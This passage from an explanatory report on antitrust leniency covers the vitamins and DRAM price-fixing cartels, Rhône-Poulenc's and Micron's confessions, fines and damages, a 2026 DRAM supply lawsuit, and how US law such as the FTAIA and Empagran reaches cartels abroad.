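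This could change a firm's decision by raising *p*, the chance that the authorities catch a silent firm. Suppose the authority has a 10% chance of finding the cartel on its own, and there is a 15% chance that another member confesses. Under the earlier formula, *p* is then about 24%, and the firm in the example stays silent. If there is also an independent 10% chance that an individual reports the cartel, *p* rises to about 31%, just above the threshold at which confession costs less than silence.

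A tip doesn't always end the company's chances of leniency, because the Division can still grant it to some firms that apply late. Glad has reported a surge in tips without giving a number, and it is too early to tell whether companies are applying sooner.

Critics reply that large rewards encourage employees to bypass the company's own reporting system. Axinn's *The DOJ's Whistleblower Program And Leniency* (2026), by a lawyer at a firm that advises companies, warns that boards may then learn of cartels too late to investigate them or apply for leniency. This would also hurt prosecutors, because a company can often supply more complete evidence than one employee. Some defence lawyers also object that a jury may distrust a witness who stands to gain from a conviction. Glad answers that witnesses from leniency applicants have always had strong incentives too, and that prosecutors look for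 documents and other evidence to support their testimony.

Under the programme, an employee who reports to the company first and to the Division within 120 days keeps the earlier date when the Division assesses the award. But King & Spalding thinks an employer's marker probably ends its employees' eligibility. If so, an employee who warns the company gives it time to obtain a marker and may lose the reward. Axinn proposes reserving the largest rewards for people who report internally first and help with an investigation that leads to a leniency application. Since a company with leniency pays no fine, those rewards would have to come from the other cartel members' fines.

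## The vitamins cartel: a confession during a merger and an open investigation

In the winter of 1998–99, the French chemical company Rhône-Poulenc told the Antitrust Division that it had been fixing vitamin prices with its two largest competitors, Roche of Switzerland and BASF of Germany. A grand jury, a panel of citizens that hears a prosecutor's evidence in secret, had been investigating the industry for more than a year. Rhône-Poulenc had also just agreed to merge with the German chemical company Hoechst. Either the investigation or the merger could have prompted the confession, and the evidence does not fully establish which did.

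### How the members divided the market

The cartel sold bulk vitamins, which other manufacturers add to animal feed, food and pills. The fullest official account, the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 21 November 2001* (2003), draws on the members' own statements and spreadsheets. It covers twelve products, each with its own group of conspirators. Roche took part in all twelve groups and BASF in ten. Rhône-Poulenc, which sold vitamins only for animal feed, took part in the groups for vitamins A, E and D3.

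Vitamins A and E made up half the market, and their prices had fallen in the late 1980s. In September 1989, executives from the three European companies met in Zurich for two days. On the first day, the marketing managers estimated world sales and divided them up, setting aside a share of vitamin E for Eisai, a Japanese producer that had not yet joined. Each firm kept roughly its 1988 share, so it could grow only as fast as the market did. On the second day, the division heads arrived to approve these quotas and assure one another that they would respect them.

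| Agreed share of world sales | Vitamin A | Vitamin E |
|---|---|---|
| Roche | 48% | 45.5% |
| BASF | 31% | 28.5% |
| Rhône-Poulenc | 21% | 16% |
| Eisai | – | 10% |

Eisai joined in January 1991, after more than a year of approaches from Roche, and received a slightly larger quota of 11%.

The marketing heads usually met each August, in a hotel in or near Basel, to prepare what they called the budget. They forecast the next year's demand and converted the percentages into tonnes for each region and country. They also decided on price increases, normally 5% at a time and often taking effect the following April. One firm, usually Roche, would announce the increase in a trade journal or to its main customers, and the others would follow. If anyone challenged them, they could say they were only following the market leader, which is legal.

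The members could not easily check the price a competitor charged on each sale, so they monitored quantities. Managers exchanged sales figures every month, and a firm that was ahead of its quota had to slow down. If it was still well ahead at the end of the year, it had to buy vitamins from the firms that had fallen short. Firms therefore had little reason to cheat, since they would have to give up whatever they gained from a secret discount. The members also used such purchases to correct other imbalances. Roche bought vitamin E from Rhône-Poulenc in 1996 to bring that firm up to its agreed share, and Roche and BASF both did so in 1997.

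Between 1990 and 1998, the average European price rose by about 40% for vitamin A and 67% for vitamin E.

### Why the cartel lasted

Connor (2006), in *The Great Global Vitamins Conspiracy*, counts 16 cartelised products, including some that the Commission did not pursue, and finds that the members controlled an average of 93% of world production at the start. Because there were few producers, the cartel had few to recruit and monitor. Vitamins are also standard products. Vitamin E of a given grade is much the same whoever makes it, so customers choose mainly on price. The members could agree on a price for the main grade and set prices for the other grades using customary premiums and discounts.

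The vitamin cartels' customers were too scattered to resist them. Roche had about 5,000 accounts in Western Europe in the 1970s, and its 26 most important customers bought only 16% of its bulk vitamins. New producers needed specialised chemistry and a plant that they could not easily convert to another vitamin. The cartels weakened where Chinese manufacturers overcame these obstacles. The vitamin C cartel, for example, collapsed in 1995, and the price then fell by more than half. Chinese manufacturers competed much less in vitamins A and E.

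French authorities carried out inspections in 1991 and January 1993, after companies that blend vitamins into animal feed complained that prices were rising by the same amount at the same time. The inspectors found nothing. A Japanese cartel member's note of a meeting eleven days after the second inspection records that Roche did not consider the inspections a problem, although it was being careful with documents.

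In 1998 the cartels in vitamins A and E were still profitable, and Connor found no sign that the members were about to fall out, but the risk of being caught had risen. Rhône-Poulenc's confession doesn't fit the pattern Stephan found in Europe, where most firms reported cartels that had already failed.

### How investigators got closer

The vitamins investigation began with Archer Daniels Midland (ADM), an American company that paid $100 million in 1996 for fixing the prices of lysine and citric acid. ADM also made vitamins. According to one account that Connor cites, in late 1996 people at ADM who were helping prosecutors with the citric acid case told them about a vitamin cartel. *U.S. Outlines How Makers of Vitamins Fixed Global Prices*, a New York Times report (Labaton and Barboza, 1999), also traced the vitamins case to the ADM investigation.

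Roche had belonged to the citric acid cartel too. In 1997 it pleaded guilty, paid $14 million and promised to cooperate. The Antitrust Division then told Roche that it was secretly investigating vitamins and invited the company to help, according to *Fighting Cartels*, a speech to Nordic competition officials by Scott Hammond, the Division's director of criminal enforcement (Hammond 2000). Hammond said the Division then interviewed two executives who had worked in both businesses, and they denied that a vitamin cartel existed. Kuno Sommer, Roche's head of vitamin marketing, later pleaded guilty to having lied to investigators in 1997. Connor reports that Sommer had agreed on the denial with colleagues beforehand, and that it slowed the inquiry considerably.

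In November 1997, a grand jury in Dallas began to investigate. The three European producers held their last joint meeting that month and decided to meet only in pairs after that. Rhône-Poulenc told the European Commission that the head of its animal and plant health business visited BASF and Roche on 22 December to withdraw from the cartel. But the Commission found that senior managers at all three companies, including the commercial director of Rhône-Poulenc's animal nutrition subsidiary, went on exchanging monthly sales figures from their homes until February 1999.

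Something similar happened at Roche. Connor recounts that in late 1997 or early 1998 a top official ordered the managers to stop the conspiracy, and that they defied the order. Roche's chairman later said that internal inquiries in 1997 and 1998 had found nothing. Any serious inquiry would have had to question Roland Brönnimann, who ran the vitamins division, took part in the cartel and sat on the company's executive committee.

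Customers were also gathering evidence. Some companies that blended vitamins suspected Roche and BASF of trying to drive them out of business by charging them high prices for ingredients while selling finished blends below cost. By March 1998, a group of buyers had sued in Dallas. On 8 May, the grand jury subpoenaed Roche's American subsidiary.

Two smaller producers then began to help the Division in secret. Bio-Products, an American company under Japanese ownership, received leniency in mid-1998 for reporting a cartel in choline chloride, or vitamin B4. In September, the Swiss firm Lonza agreed to plead guilty in connection with vitamin B3. Neither could provide much evidence about vitamins A and E, but the Division now had cooperating witnesses in the industry. Also in September, the Division won a trial against three ADM executives over lysine.

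Rhône-Poulenc and Hoechst announced their merger plan on 1 December 1998. The date of Rhône-Poulenc's leniency application is less certain. Connor gives December, January and February in different passages, while Labaton and Barboza, writing on 21 May 1999, said the company had come forward three months earlier. Connor also repeats a rumour that the company's managers secretly recorded a cartel meeting for the Division in February, which the Division has never confirmed. If the rumour is true, some of the last contacts between cartel members may have happened under the Division's direction.

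Because the investigation was already open, Rhône-Poulenc presumably qualified under the rules for late applicants, which did not guarantee protection for its employees. Gary Spratling, then the Antitrust Division's deputy head for criminal enforcement, said that Rhône-Poulenc's information was what the Division needed to crack the cartel (U.S. Department of Justice, *F. Hoffmann-La Roche and BASF Agree to Pay Record Criminal Fines*, 1999).

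### Why Rhône-Poulenc confessed

Public documents show when the merger was announced, that Rhône-Poulenc cooperated, and what it gained, but not why it came forward. Aventis, the company formed by the merger, told the Commission that Rhône-Poulenc had disclosed the cartel voluntarily, but Aventis was asking for immunity at the time and had good reason to say so.

Unnamed lawyers told Labaton and Barboza that the merger was a large part of the reason for the confession. The $22 billion merger needed approval from antitrust officials in the United States and Europe. Connor also argues that the companies could not complete it while facing unknown penalties for price-fixing. Hoechst was at risk of penalties too because, according to Connor, it had run a vitamin B12 cartel with Rhône-Poulenc. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on anonymous sources and on the timing. The Commission approved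 the merger on 9 August 1999, but this does not settle the matter, since the confession could have removed an obstacle or the cartel could never have been one.

Hammond thought instead that Rhône-Poulenc mainly wanted to avoid a conviction and a heavy fine. He said prison was "probably not the major inducement", because the executives responsible lived outside the United States and its extradition treaty with France did not cover antitrust offences. Hammond knew the case well, but he was also trying to persuade his audience that leniency could work in countries that do not imprison price-fixers. By his own account, six Swiss and German executives from Roche and BASF travelled to the United States to serve prison sentences, although their countries' treaties did not cover antitrust either. If they went to prison voluntarily, the threat of American prosecution may have worried the French executives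 too.

The potential fine alone would probably have been reason enough to confess. Connor estimates that Rhône-Poulenc could have paid as much as $450 million in the United States (a large *F* in the earlier calculation), and by late 1998 its chance of escaping was shrinking (a rising *p*). Rhône-Poulenc also had few rivals for full leniency. Roche could not qualify in the United States because it had led the cartel, and the Commission later ruled that neither Roche nor BASF could qualify because both were instigators. That left Eisai, at least for vitamin E. Eisai faced the same investigation but had no merger to complete, and it agreed to plead guilty only in September 1999. This is weak evidence that the merger made Rhône-Poulenc move sooner, since Eisai also sold much less and may have felt less exposed.

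Rhône-Poulenc seems to have gone first to the authority that threatened it most, the US Antitrust Division, which had a grand jury investigating and could promise leniency in advance. The European Commission had not been investigating, and its 1996 policy left applicants waiting years to learn their reward. Rhône-Poulenc approached the Commission only on 12 May 1999, about three months or more after it had gone to the Americans and eight days before they announced the case. It could not have obtained leniency from the French authority, because France had no leniency programme until 2001.

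### What the members paid

On 20 May 1999, the Justice Department announced that Roche would plead guilty and pay $500 million, then the department's largest criminal fine. BASF agreed to pay $225 million. According to Labaton and Barboza, Spratling said federal sentencing guidelines would have allowed fines of up to $1.3 billion for Roche and $300 million for BASF. The Division did not charge Rhône-Poulenc or its executives.

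| | Rhône-Poulenc | Roche | BASF |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fine | None | $500 million | $225 million |
| EU fine, November 2001 | €5.04 million | €462 million | €296.16 million |
| Canadian fine, September 1999 | C$14 million | C$48 million | C$18 million |
| Executives sent to US prisons | None | 3 | 3 |

Sommer received four months in prison and a $100,000 fine. Connor describes him as the first European to agree to serve time in the United States for price-fixing. Brönnimann received five months, the longest term of the six executives. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Foreign Executives of Leading European Vitamin Firms Agree to Plead Guilty* (2000) announced four months for Andreas Hauri, another former Roche marketing director, and three to three and a half months for three former BASF executives.

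Leniency in the United States did not protect Rhône-Poulenc elsewhere. In Canada, it pleaded guilty and paid a fine. In Europe, Roche and BASF wrote to the Commission about a week before Rhône-Poulenc did, offering to cooperate, but they supplied no evidence until June. Rhône-Poulenc gave the Commission a written account of the vitamin A and E cartels on 19 May and added details six days later. The Commission decided that this was the first decisive evidence and cancelled Rhône-Poulenc's fines for both vitamins, which would otherwise have totalled €108.3 million.

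Rhône-Poulenc's statements had not given the European Commission decisive evidence about vitamin D3, which Roche supplied in July. The Commission started with a fine of €11.2 million, halved it because Rhône-Poulenc had played only a passive part, and took off another 10% because Aventis did not contest the facts. The remaining €5.04 million was small for a company of that size, but it shows why a firm that confesses to one cartel needs to check its other products quickly. In all, the Commission fined eight companies €855 million. Five others escaped fines because their cartels had ended more than five years before the investigation began.

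Leniency also did not cancel customers' claims. ACPERA, which limits what a leniency applicant owes them, was not passed until 2004. In November 1999, seven producers, including Rhône-Poulenc, agreed to pay American buyers $1.05 billion, according to Natural Products Insider's *Vitamin Suit Settled*. Lawyers' fees added more than $120 million. The buyers were to recover about 20% of what they had spent on vitamins, but one critic, quoted in California Healthline's *Vitamin Cartel*, objected that the cartel had overcharged them by 33%. About 300 companies, including many of the largest buyers, left the settlement and sued separately. Connor reports that those with a known settlement recovered about five times as much per dollar of purchases. Some foreign buyers also sued in American courts, in the *Empagran* case.

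Connor estimates that Rhône-Poulenc eventually paid private claimants worldwide between $274 million and $324 million, compared with about $19 million in fines. Its confession was therefore expensive, but Roche paid about $2.5 billion in fines and damages.

The cartels had cost their customers more than the members paid in fines and settlements. Connor estimates that they raised American prices by an average of 44%, with increases ranging from 16% to 80% across products. These figures come from an economist working for the plaintiffs, who used statistical models to compare actual prices with those predicted from costs and demand. The producers blamed the increases on higher costs, a weak dollar and growing demand, but their internal records did little to support these explanations. Worldwide, Connor puts the overcharge in the 1990s at about $7.6 billion, although the estimate for countries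 outside North America and Europe rests partly on assumed rates. Fines and private settlements came to between $4.8 billion and $5.3 billion. Most of that money went to the United States, while buyers in much of Asia, Africa and Latin America received almost nothing.

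## The memory-chip cartel: a confession after a subpoena

It is hard to tell whether a merger or a criminal investigation made Rhône-Poulenc confess in the vitamins case, because the two overlapped. Micron's confession in the memory-chip case has fewer possible causes. On 17 June 2002, the American chipmaker received a grand jury subpoena, an order to hand over documents, about its contacts with competitors. It had no merger to protect, because talks about a deal with its Korean competitor Hynix had broken down in April. Micron cooperated and paid no fine in the United States or Europe, while the four other leading producers paid a total of $729 million in American fines.

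### How the chipmakers coordinated prices

DRAM (dynamic random access memory) holds the data a computer is currently using. Chips of a given type are largely interchangeable, so computer makers choose between suppliers mainly on price. Micron told investors in its annual report for 2004 that it owned most of its factories and that many of their costs did not vary with output. A company with such costs has reason to keep selling when prices are low, and it gains a great deal if its competitors agree on higher ones.

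The vitamin producers met every August to divide the world market by tonnage, but the DRAM producers mostly talked in pairs, according to the European Commission's press release *Antitrust* (2010). They shared secret information and coordinated the prices they quoted to large makers of personal computers and servers. The Commission dated the cartel from July 1998, and the American charges covered April 1999 onwards. Both authorities put its end at 15 June 2002, two days before Micron's subpoena.

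The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Samsung Executives Agree To Plead Guilty, Serve Jail Time* (2006) names Dell, Hewlett-Packard, Compaq, IBM, Apple and Gateway as customers the cartel directly affected. The producers agreed on price levels for particular customers, issued quotations to match, and exchanged sales figures to check compliance. A buyer that asked several producers for quotations would have seemed to be getting competing offers.

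Information about competitors' prices also circulated inside Micron. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2004) with Alfred Censullo, Micron's regional sales manager for upstate New York, describes weekly conference calls among the managers who handled the largest customers. They recommended prices and discussed what competing suppliers would charge the same customers in upcoming negotiations. Censullo, whose customers included IBM's server division, wrote some of this down in his notebooks.

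The cartel did not keep prices high throughout. Micron's annual sales fell from $6.4 billion in 2000 to $2.6 billion in 2002, when it lost $907 million. Prices rose sharply for a few months during that period. AnandTech's *DRAM Price Fixing* includes a timeline showing that by 18 February 2002, Hynix and Samsung had raised their contract prices six times in three months. In April, Michael Dell, head of the computer company Dell, accused memory makers of "cartel like behavior". His complaint may have drawn the Antitrust Division's attention, but the timing alone does not prove it.

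### When Micron applied

Several producers received subpoenas in June 2002. Micron confirmed that it had received one, and Kipp Bedard, a vice president, said the company did not believe it had broken American antitrust law, according to CRN's *Feds Investigate Four Chip Makers*. Customers filed the first lawsuit in federal court four days after the subpoena, and by 19 September there were sixteen.

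Micron told many of its employees about the investigation. In response, Censullo added words, phrases and symbols to his notebooks to change the meaning of what he had written. He also removed and initially withheld 14 pages where the changes were obvious. The U.S. Department of Justice charged him with obstructing the investigation from June to November 2002. He pleaded guilty in January 2004 and served six months of home detention, although the maximum sentence was ten years in prison.

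The date Micron sought leniency in the United States is not public, and accounts conflict on whether its application or the subpoena came first. *Commission Issues Its First Cartel Settlement Decision In The DRAM Case* (2010), a memorandum by Cleary Gottlieb, the law firm that represented Hynix in the European settlement, states that Micron's application triggered the American investigation. If so, Micron had already confessed when the subpoena arrived. Prosecutors might have served it anyway, because the other producers could have guessed that Micron had confessed if it were the only large producer not subpoenaed.

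Bedard's denial makes it less likely that Micron confessed before the subpoena, because a listed company that had just confessed to a crime would have taken a serious legal risk by telling the public that it did not think it had committed one. Micron more probably received the subpoena first and applied for leniency after its lawyers had examined the documents. Censullo's conduct doesn't establish which came first, since an employee can tamper with evidence whether or not the company has confessed.

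Micron had probably applied for leniency in the United States by the end of 2002. The European Commission recorded that Micron informed it of the cartel that year, and it would have been reckless to do so while still open to American prosecution. News of the arrangement came out slowly. In January 2004, InternetNews' *DOJ May Settle with Memory Chip Maker* still described a deal as anticipated. Micron's account of its legal proceedings for that year mentioned full and active cooperation but not leniency. By October 2005, *Price-Fixing Costs Samsung $300M* (Mark, 2005) reported that Micron was in the leniency programme in exchange for its complete cooperation.

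Much less is known about what Micron handed over. After Infineon's fine, Micron's chief executive, Steve Appleton, said the company had been "giving evidence" to the Justice Department and expected no fine, according to PowerPulse's *Micron Technology Reports It Will Not Be Penalized*, but he did not describe the evidence. He also argued that producers could not control the price of DRAM unless they controlled the whole market, and complained that the department disliked any contact between competitors. Micron could evidently cooperate without its chief executive accepting that the cartel had done much harm.

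### How the subpoena changed the calculation

The subpoena changed several quantities in the earlier cost calculation. It raised *p*, the chance that a silent firm would be caught. The cartel had stopped, so *G*, the future profit from it, was close to zero. Customers were already suing, so a firm that stayed silent no longer had much hope of avoiding a damages claim.

Confession was still expensive, because Congress did not limit a leniency applicant's damages until 2004. In the earlier example, a firm with no future cartel profits and no damages relief would owe $600 million if it confessed and $1,000 million if it stayed silent and was caught. It would expect to save money by confessing only if it thought the chance of being caught was above 60%. Few firms would think the chance was that high when nobody was investigating their cartel, but a firm that had received a grand jury subpoena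 easily could.

The other producers faced the same grand jury, and only one company could receive full leniency. Micron was also losing money, and a fine as large as Infineon's $160 million would have been about 6% of Micron's 2002 sales. These pressures would explain an early application, although Micron has not said which mattered most.

The Commission had revised its leniency policy four months before the subpoena, so European law offered Micron better terms than it had offered Rhône-Poulenc in 1999. Micron could therefore seek protection from both authorities without having to wait eight years, until the European case ended, to learn its reward.

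If Micron applied after the investigation began, its employees had no guarantee of protection. But the Division charged no Micron employee with price-fixing in the first wave of cases. Of the twelve people it had charged by March 2006, eleven worked for Samsung, Hynix or Infineon. The twelfth, Censullo, was charged with obstruction. In his plea agreement, the Division promised not to prosecute him for any part in the cartel as long as he cooperated.

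### What the other producers paid

Infineon, a German company, pleaded guilty in October 2004. Hynix followed in May 2005 and Samsung, the largest producer, in November. Elpida, a Japanese company, agreed to plead guilty in January 2006. Samsung was later the firm that confessed in the LCD panel case.

| | US fine | Executives' jail terms agreed or imposed by March 2006 | EU fine, May 2010 | EU reduction for cooperation |
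|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micron | None | None | None | 100% |
| Samsung | $300 million | Three people, 7 to 8 months | €145.7 million | 18% |
| Hynix | $185 million | Four people, 5 to 8 months | €51.5 million | 27% |
| Infineon | $160 million | Four people, 4 to 6 months | €56.7 million | 45% |
| Elpida | $84 million | None | €8.5 million, jointly with NEC and Hitachi | 18% |

Each of the eleven executives also agreed to pay $250,000. They were fairly senior. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Korean Executives Agree To Plead Guilty, Serve Jail Time* (2006), for example, lists Hynix's head of worldwide sales and marketing, who received eight months in jail when the maximum for price-fixing was three years. Cleary Gottlieb adds that the Division eventually obtained jail terms at Elpida too.

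The European case ended on 19 May 2010 with fines of €331 million. The decision covered ten producers: the five in the table plus NEC, Hitachi, Mitsubishi, Toshiba and Nanya. Only Infineon was European, but all ten sold chips in Europe. Micron paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel to the Commission.

The memory-chip case was the Commission's first cartel settlement. Under a procedure introduced in 2008, the Commission shows companies its main evidence and the likely range of their fines. If they admit their part in the cartel, it reduces their fines by 10% and can issue a shorter decision. Cleary Gottlieb found it odd that the case had moved so slowly when the five largest producers were all cooperating, and suggested that the Commission might have delayed it to use as a test of the new procedure.

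The European fines were lower than the American ones, both in total and for each company that paid in both places. Cleary Gottlieb thought this was partly because the European DRAM market was about 60% as large as the American one.

### What a confession under subpoena is worth

If the subpoena did come first, Micron arguably received too much leniency for what it disclosed. The Antitrust Division already suspected the industry and had ordered Micron to produce the relevant documents. A company in that position has an incentive to admit only what prosecutors are likely to find. A firm that comes forward unprompted reveals a crime that prosecutors might never have discovered, yet the Division can spare both firms from prosecution entirely.

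Defenders of leniency would reply that Micron's evidence helped to convict the others. A subpoena can compel a company to produce documents but not to explain them, and an employee can tamper with them first, as Censullo did. Many of the people involved worked in Korea, Germany or Japan. The rule for late applicants also lends the reply some support, since the Division must have judged its own evidence against Micron insufficient before granting leniency, though outsiders can't check that judgement.

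The sequence of guilty pleas suggests that Micron deserves only part of the credit. Infineon pleaded guilty 28 months after the subpoenas, a delay that does not suggest Micron had given prosecutors a complete case. The U.S. Department of Justice then said that Infineon would provide "valuable assistance" in the continuing investigation, and the two largest fines came over the following 13 months. The executives who pleaded guilty in 2006 also promised to cooperate. Micron's help probably made the later convictions easier to win, but there is no public evidence that it was enough on its own, or that the Division would have failed without it.

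The objection is weaker in Europe. Commission officials credited Micron with revealing the cartel to them, although they could have learned of the American investigation from newspapers, which had reported the subpoenas in June 2002. Infineon, Hynix, Samsung, Elpida and NEC applied for leniency between December 2003 and February 2006, the earliest about a year or more after Micron. An American subpoena thus seems to have led Micron to inform the Commission well before any other producer was willing to.

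### The 2026 lawsuit over DRAM supply

Samsung, Micron and Hynix, now called SK Hynix, are again accused of colluding over DRAM. On 25 June 2026, 17 consumers and small businesses sued them in a federal court in California. LitNews' *Judge Refuses to Dismiss DRAM Supply Conspiracy Suit* (2026) summarizes their complaint. The plaintiffs say the three companies had more than 91% of world DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2025. They allege that the companies conspired to restrict the supply of conventional chips, starting with production cuts in late 2022, and that prices later rose by 697% over 18 months. No court has found that the companies made any such agreement.

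The plaintiffs have no direct evidence of a conspiracy, and similar behaviour alone does not prove one. Federal courts had already declined twice to infer an agreement from parallel production cuts in this industry (James, 2026, *Inside the history of DRAM price-fixing lawsuits*). The companies called the new case a "repackaged version" of one that an appeals court had rejected (Law360, *Samsung, Other Chipmakers Want Price-Fixing Suit Tossed*). The earlier case concerned supply between 2016 and 2018.

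Judge Noël Wise let the new case proceed on 14 November 2026. She agreed with the companies that their move into high-bandwidth memory, a stacked form of DRAM used in AI processors, was not suspicious by itself, because it was more profitable. She gave more weight to what they allegedly did alongside it:

- They committed themselves to long-term contracts for high-bandwidth memory, while Samsung and SK Hynix reportedly refused such contracts to major buyers of conventional chips.
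- All three decided within the same quarter to wind down DDR4, an older type of DRAM that was still in wide use.
- Samsung and Micron delayed or halted new factories despite record prices.
- In January 2026, all three began asking customers nearly identical questions before selling to them.

The companies argued that demand from AI had outgrown supply. Wise replied that the customer questions had begun years after the AI boom did. At this stage she had to assume that the plaintiffs' factual claims were true, so she ruled only that those claims could support a finding of conspiracy. The companies' formal answers are due on 7 December 2026.

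No authority appears to have announced an investigation of the three companies over this conduct, and none of them has publicly said that it is seeking leniency. This is only weak evidence that nobody has applied, because applications are normally secret. *Korean prosecutors raid Rambus, Montage, and Renesas* (Hsiao, 2026) reports raids on 15 July over suspected price-fixing in a neighbouring market, the small chips that connect memory to processors. The prosecutors found that lead themselves, according to a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, *涉嫌“串通价格”：中国半导体企业澜起科技遭韩国调查* (2026). Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron buy those chips, so they may be among the victims in that case.

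## US and EU law over prices fixed abroad

The memory-chip producers that pleaded guilty in the United States were all foreign, and the vitamin producers had met in and around Basel, but neither fact protected them. American courts ask whether a cartel's members meant to raise prices in the United States and succeeded, so managers who meet in Basel or Taiwan can commit an American crime without entering the United States. If the courts had considered only where the meetings took place, many foreign firms would have had no reason to fear an American fine or to confess to the Antitrust Division.

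### How the effects test developed

The US Supreme Court at first declined to apply the Sherman Act to conduct abroad. In *American Banana* (1909), one American fruit company accused another of breaking the Act in Central America. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes held that the law of the country where a person acts normally decides whether the act is lawful.

Later courts moved away from this rule, as Judge Bruce Selya of the federal appeals court in Boston recounted (Selya (1997), in *United States v. Nippon Paper Industries Co., Ltd*). In *Alcoa* (1945), the government sued a Canadian aluminium company over agreements made abroad. Judge Learned Hand ruled that the Sherman Act covers foreign conduct that was intended to affect imports into the United States and did so. Lawyers call this the effects test. In *Hartford Fire* (1993), a case about insurers in London who had conspired to change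 the terms of insurance sold in America, the Supreme Court endorsed the test but required the effect to be substantial as well as intended.

These were all civil cases, and *Nippon Paper* tested whether prosecutors could use the same rule. According to the indictment, Japanese manufacturers met in Japan in 1990 and agreed on the price of thermal fax paper in North America. They sold the paper in Japan to independent trading houses, on condition that the trading houses resell it in North America at set prices. Nippon Paper then checked that American customers had paid those prices. It sold about $6.1 million of the paper for the American market that year.

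The trial court dismissed the charge because everything Nippon Paper had allegedly done took place in Japan. On appeal, the company, supported by the Japanese government, argued that no court had convicted anyone under the Sherman Act for wholly foreign conduct, and that judges should read criminal laws narrowly when their scope is in doubt. Selya replied that civil and criminal cases depend on the same sentence of the same statute, so if it covered the London insurers in a civil suit, it could not mean something else in a prosecution. The court added that a decision for the company would reward firms for putting as many borders as possible between their agreement and its victims. The U.S. Department of Justice quoted that passage when it announced the ruling.

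The government won this legal argument but lost the case. The 1998 trial ended in a hung jury (Los Angeles Times' *Antitrust Prosecutors Hope to Retry Nippon* (1998)), and a year later the trial judge ruled for the company (Wall Street Journal's *Nippon Paper Wins Case By U.S. on Price Fixing* (1999)). Foreign firms learned that prosecutors could charge them for meetings held entirely abroad, but that a jury might not convict.

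### Three panels and the FTAIA

Congress had meanwhile limited the Sherman Act's application to foreign trade. American exporters worried that courts would punish them for arrangements that affected only foreign customers. The Foreign Trade Antitrust Improvements Act of 1982 (FTAIA) therefore excludes most foreign commerce from the Sherman Act and then brings some of it back. A court can apply it in three steps:

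1. Does the conduct involve import commerce, such as a foreign producer's sales to buyers in the United States? If so, the FTAIA does not apply and the Sherman Act does.
2. If not, did the conduct have a "direct, substantial, and reasonably foreseeable effect" on commerce within the United States, on imports, or on an American exporter's business? If it did not, the Sherman Act does not apply.
3. If it did, does that effect give rise to the claim before the court? A plaintiff whose loss has some other cause cannot recover.

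The cartel in LCD panels, the flat screens used in laptops, monitors and phones, shows that the reach of US and EU law depends heavily on the route a product takes. Its members agreed on prices in Taiwan and sold panels all over the world.

| Where the panel went | Import commerce? | Can the US government prosecute over it? | Can the firm that bought the panel sue under the Sherman Act? |
|---|---|---|---|
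| To a buyer in the United States | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Into a laptop built abroad and then imported | No | Yes, if the effect on US laptop prices was direct, substantial and foreseeable | Generally not, if it bought the panel abroad |
| Into a laptop built and sold abroad | No | No, unless the sale affected US commerce in some other way | No |

The cartel fixed the price of at least $71.8 billion of panels worldwide, according to the US government's May 2015 brief to the Supreme Court (Verrilli, Baer and colleagues, *Brief for the United States in Opposition*). Panels worth about $638 million, less than 1% of the total, entered the United States on their own. Another $23.5 billion, about a third, arrived inside laptops and monitors. If American law had covered only panels imported on their own, the cartel could have avoided most of its potential liability by leaving assembly to factories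 in China or Mexico.

### Why foreign buyers could not sue over vitamins

The Supreme Court considered the link between a cartel's effect in the United States and the plaintiff's loss in *Empagran* (2004), a suit over the vitamins cartel. The plaintiffs were companies from Ecuador, Panama and Ukraine that had bought vitamins outside the United States. The cartel had also raised American prices, and American buyers could sue. The FTAIA requires an effect that gives rise to "a claim", and the foreign companies argued that the Americans' claim was enough to let them sue too.

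Justice Stephen Breyer rejected this reading. The Congressional Research Service's *FTAIA Limits Availability of U.S. Courts to Foreign Antitrust Plaintiffs* (2005) summarises the rule that foreign buyers cannot sue under the Sherman Act if their loss arose independently of the harm to American commerce, even when the same cartel caused both. Breyer thought it reasonable for the United States to punish foreign conduct that harmed people in America, but saw little reason for it to override other countries' decisions about how to protect their own customers.

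The plaintiffs could still try to show that their losses were not independent of the cartel's effect in America. In a world market, a cartel may need high American prices to stop traders from buying cheaply there and reselling elsewhere. A British computer maker made this argument about the memory-chip cartel, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected it in 2008. The court required the American effect to be the proximate cause of the foreign loss, not just one of the conditions that made it possible.

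*Empagran* also affected leniency. Germany, Canada and other governments had warned the Court that firms would be less willing to confess if every customer in the world could then claim treble damages in America. Their concern was well founded at the time. In the earlier example, suppose foreign buyers had lost another $400 million and could also sue for treble damages. Without ACPERA, the threshold for confessing would rise from 65% to 83%. ACPERA became law eight days after the decision, and under it the same foreign claims would raise the threshold only from 30% to about 32%.

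*Empagran's Complicated Legacy* (2024) describes a criticism of the ruling by the legal scholar Ralf Michaels. He noted that Breyer wrote about protecting Canadian, British and Japanese customers, although none of the named plaintiffs came from those countries. They came from countries without effective remedies against a global cartel, so respecting their governments' authority meant in practice that they recovered nothing. Connor's finding that vitamin buyers in much of Asia, Africa and Latin America received little compensation supports Michaels's point.

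### A conviction in one court and no damages in another

Two appeals courts then considered the LCD cartel. A San Francisco jury had convicted AU Optronics, a Taiwanese producer that had refused to plead guilty, along with its American subsidiary and two executives. On appeal, the company argued that most of its panels had gone to factories outside the United States.

The Ninth Circuit upheld the convictions in *United States v. Hsiung* on 10 July 2014 (McKeown 2014). The court relied on the cartel's direct sales of panels to American buyers, which were import commerce, and did not decide whether panels inside imported laptops would have been enough. AU Optronics later objected that nobody had proved it made any of those sales itself. The government answered that each member of a conspiracy is responsible for what the others do to carry it out. On that view, a firm can be guilty in America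 because of its partners' sales there, even if it never ships anything there itself.

The court replaced this opinion on 30 January 2015 with an amended version, *United States v. Hui Hsiung*, which also upheld the convictions on the basis of the panels inside finished products. A panel made up 70–80% of the cost of a monitor and 30–40% of the cost of a laptop, so an increase in its price soon reached the buyer. Dell had a factory in Malaysia that made products only for the American market. The government's expert admitted that there was little good data on how panels travelled from the cartel's plants into American computers. But the judges only had to decide whether a reasonable jury could have found the connection direct, and they concluded that it could.

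The amended opinion appears to overstate how many price-fixed panels AU Optronics imported. It puts the number at more than a million a month for that company alone, which would be at least 48 million over four years. The government's expert counted 2.6 million for the whole cartel between 2001 and 2006, and the government told the Supreme Court that the judges' conclusion rested on the expert's data. Even 2.6 million panels are ample proof of import commerce.

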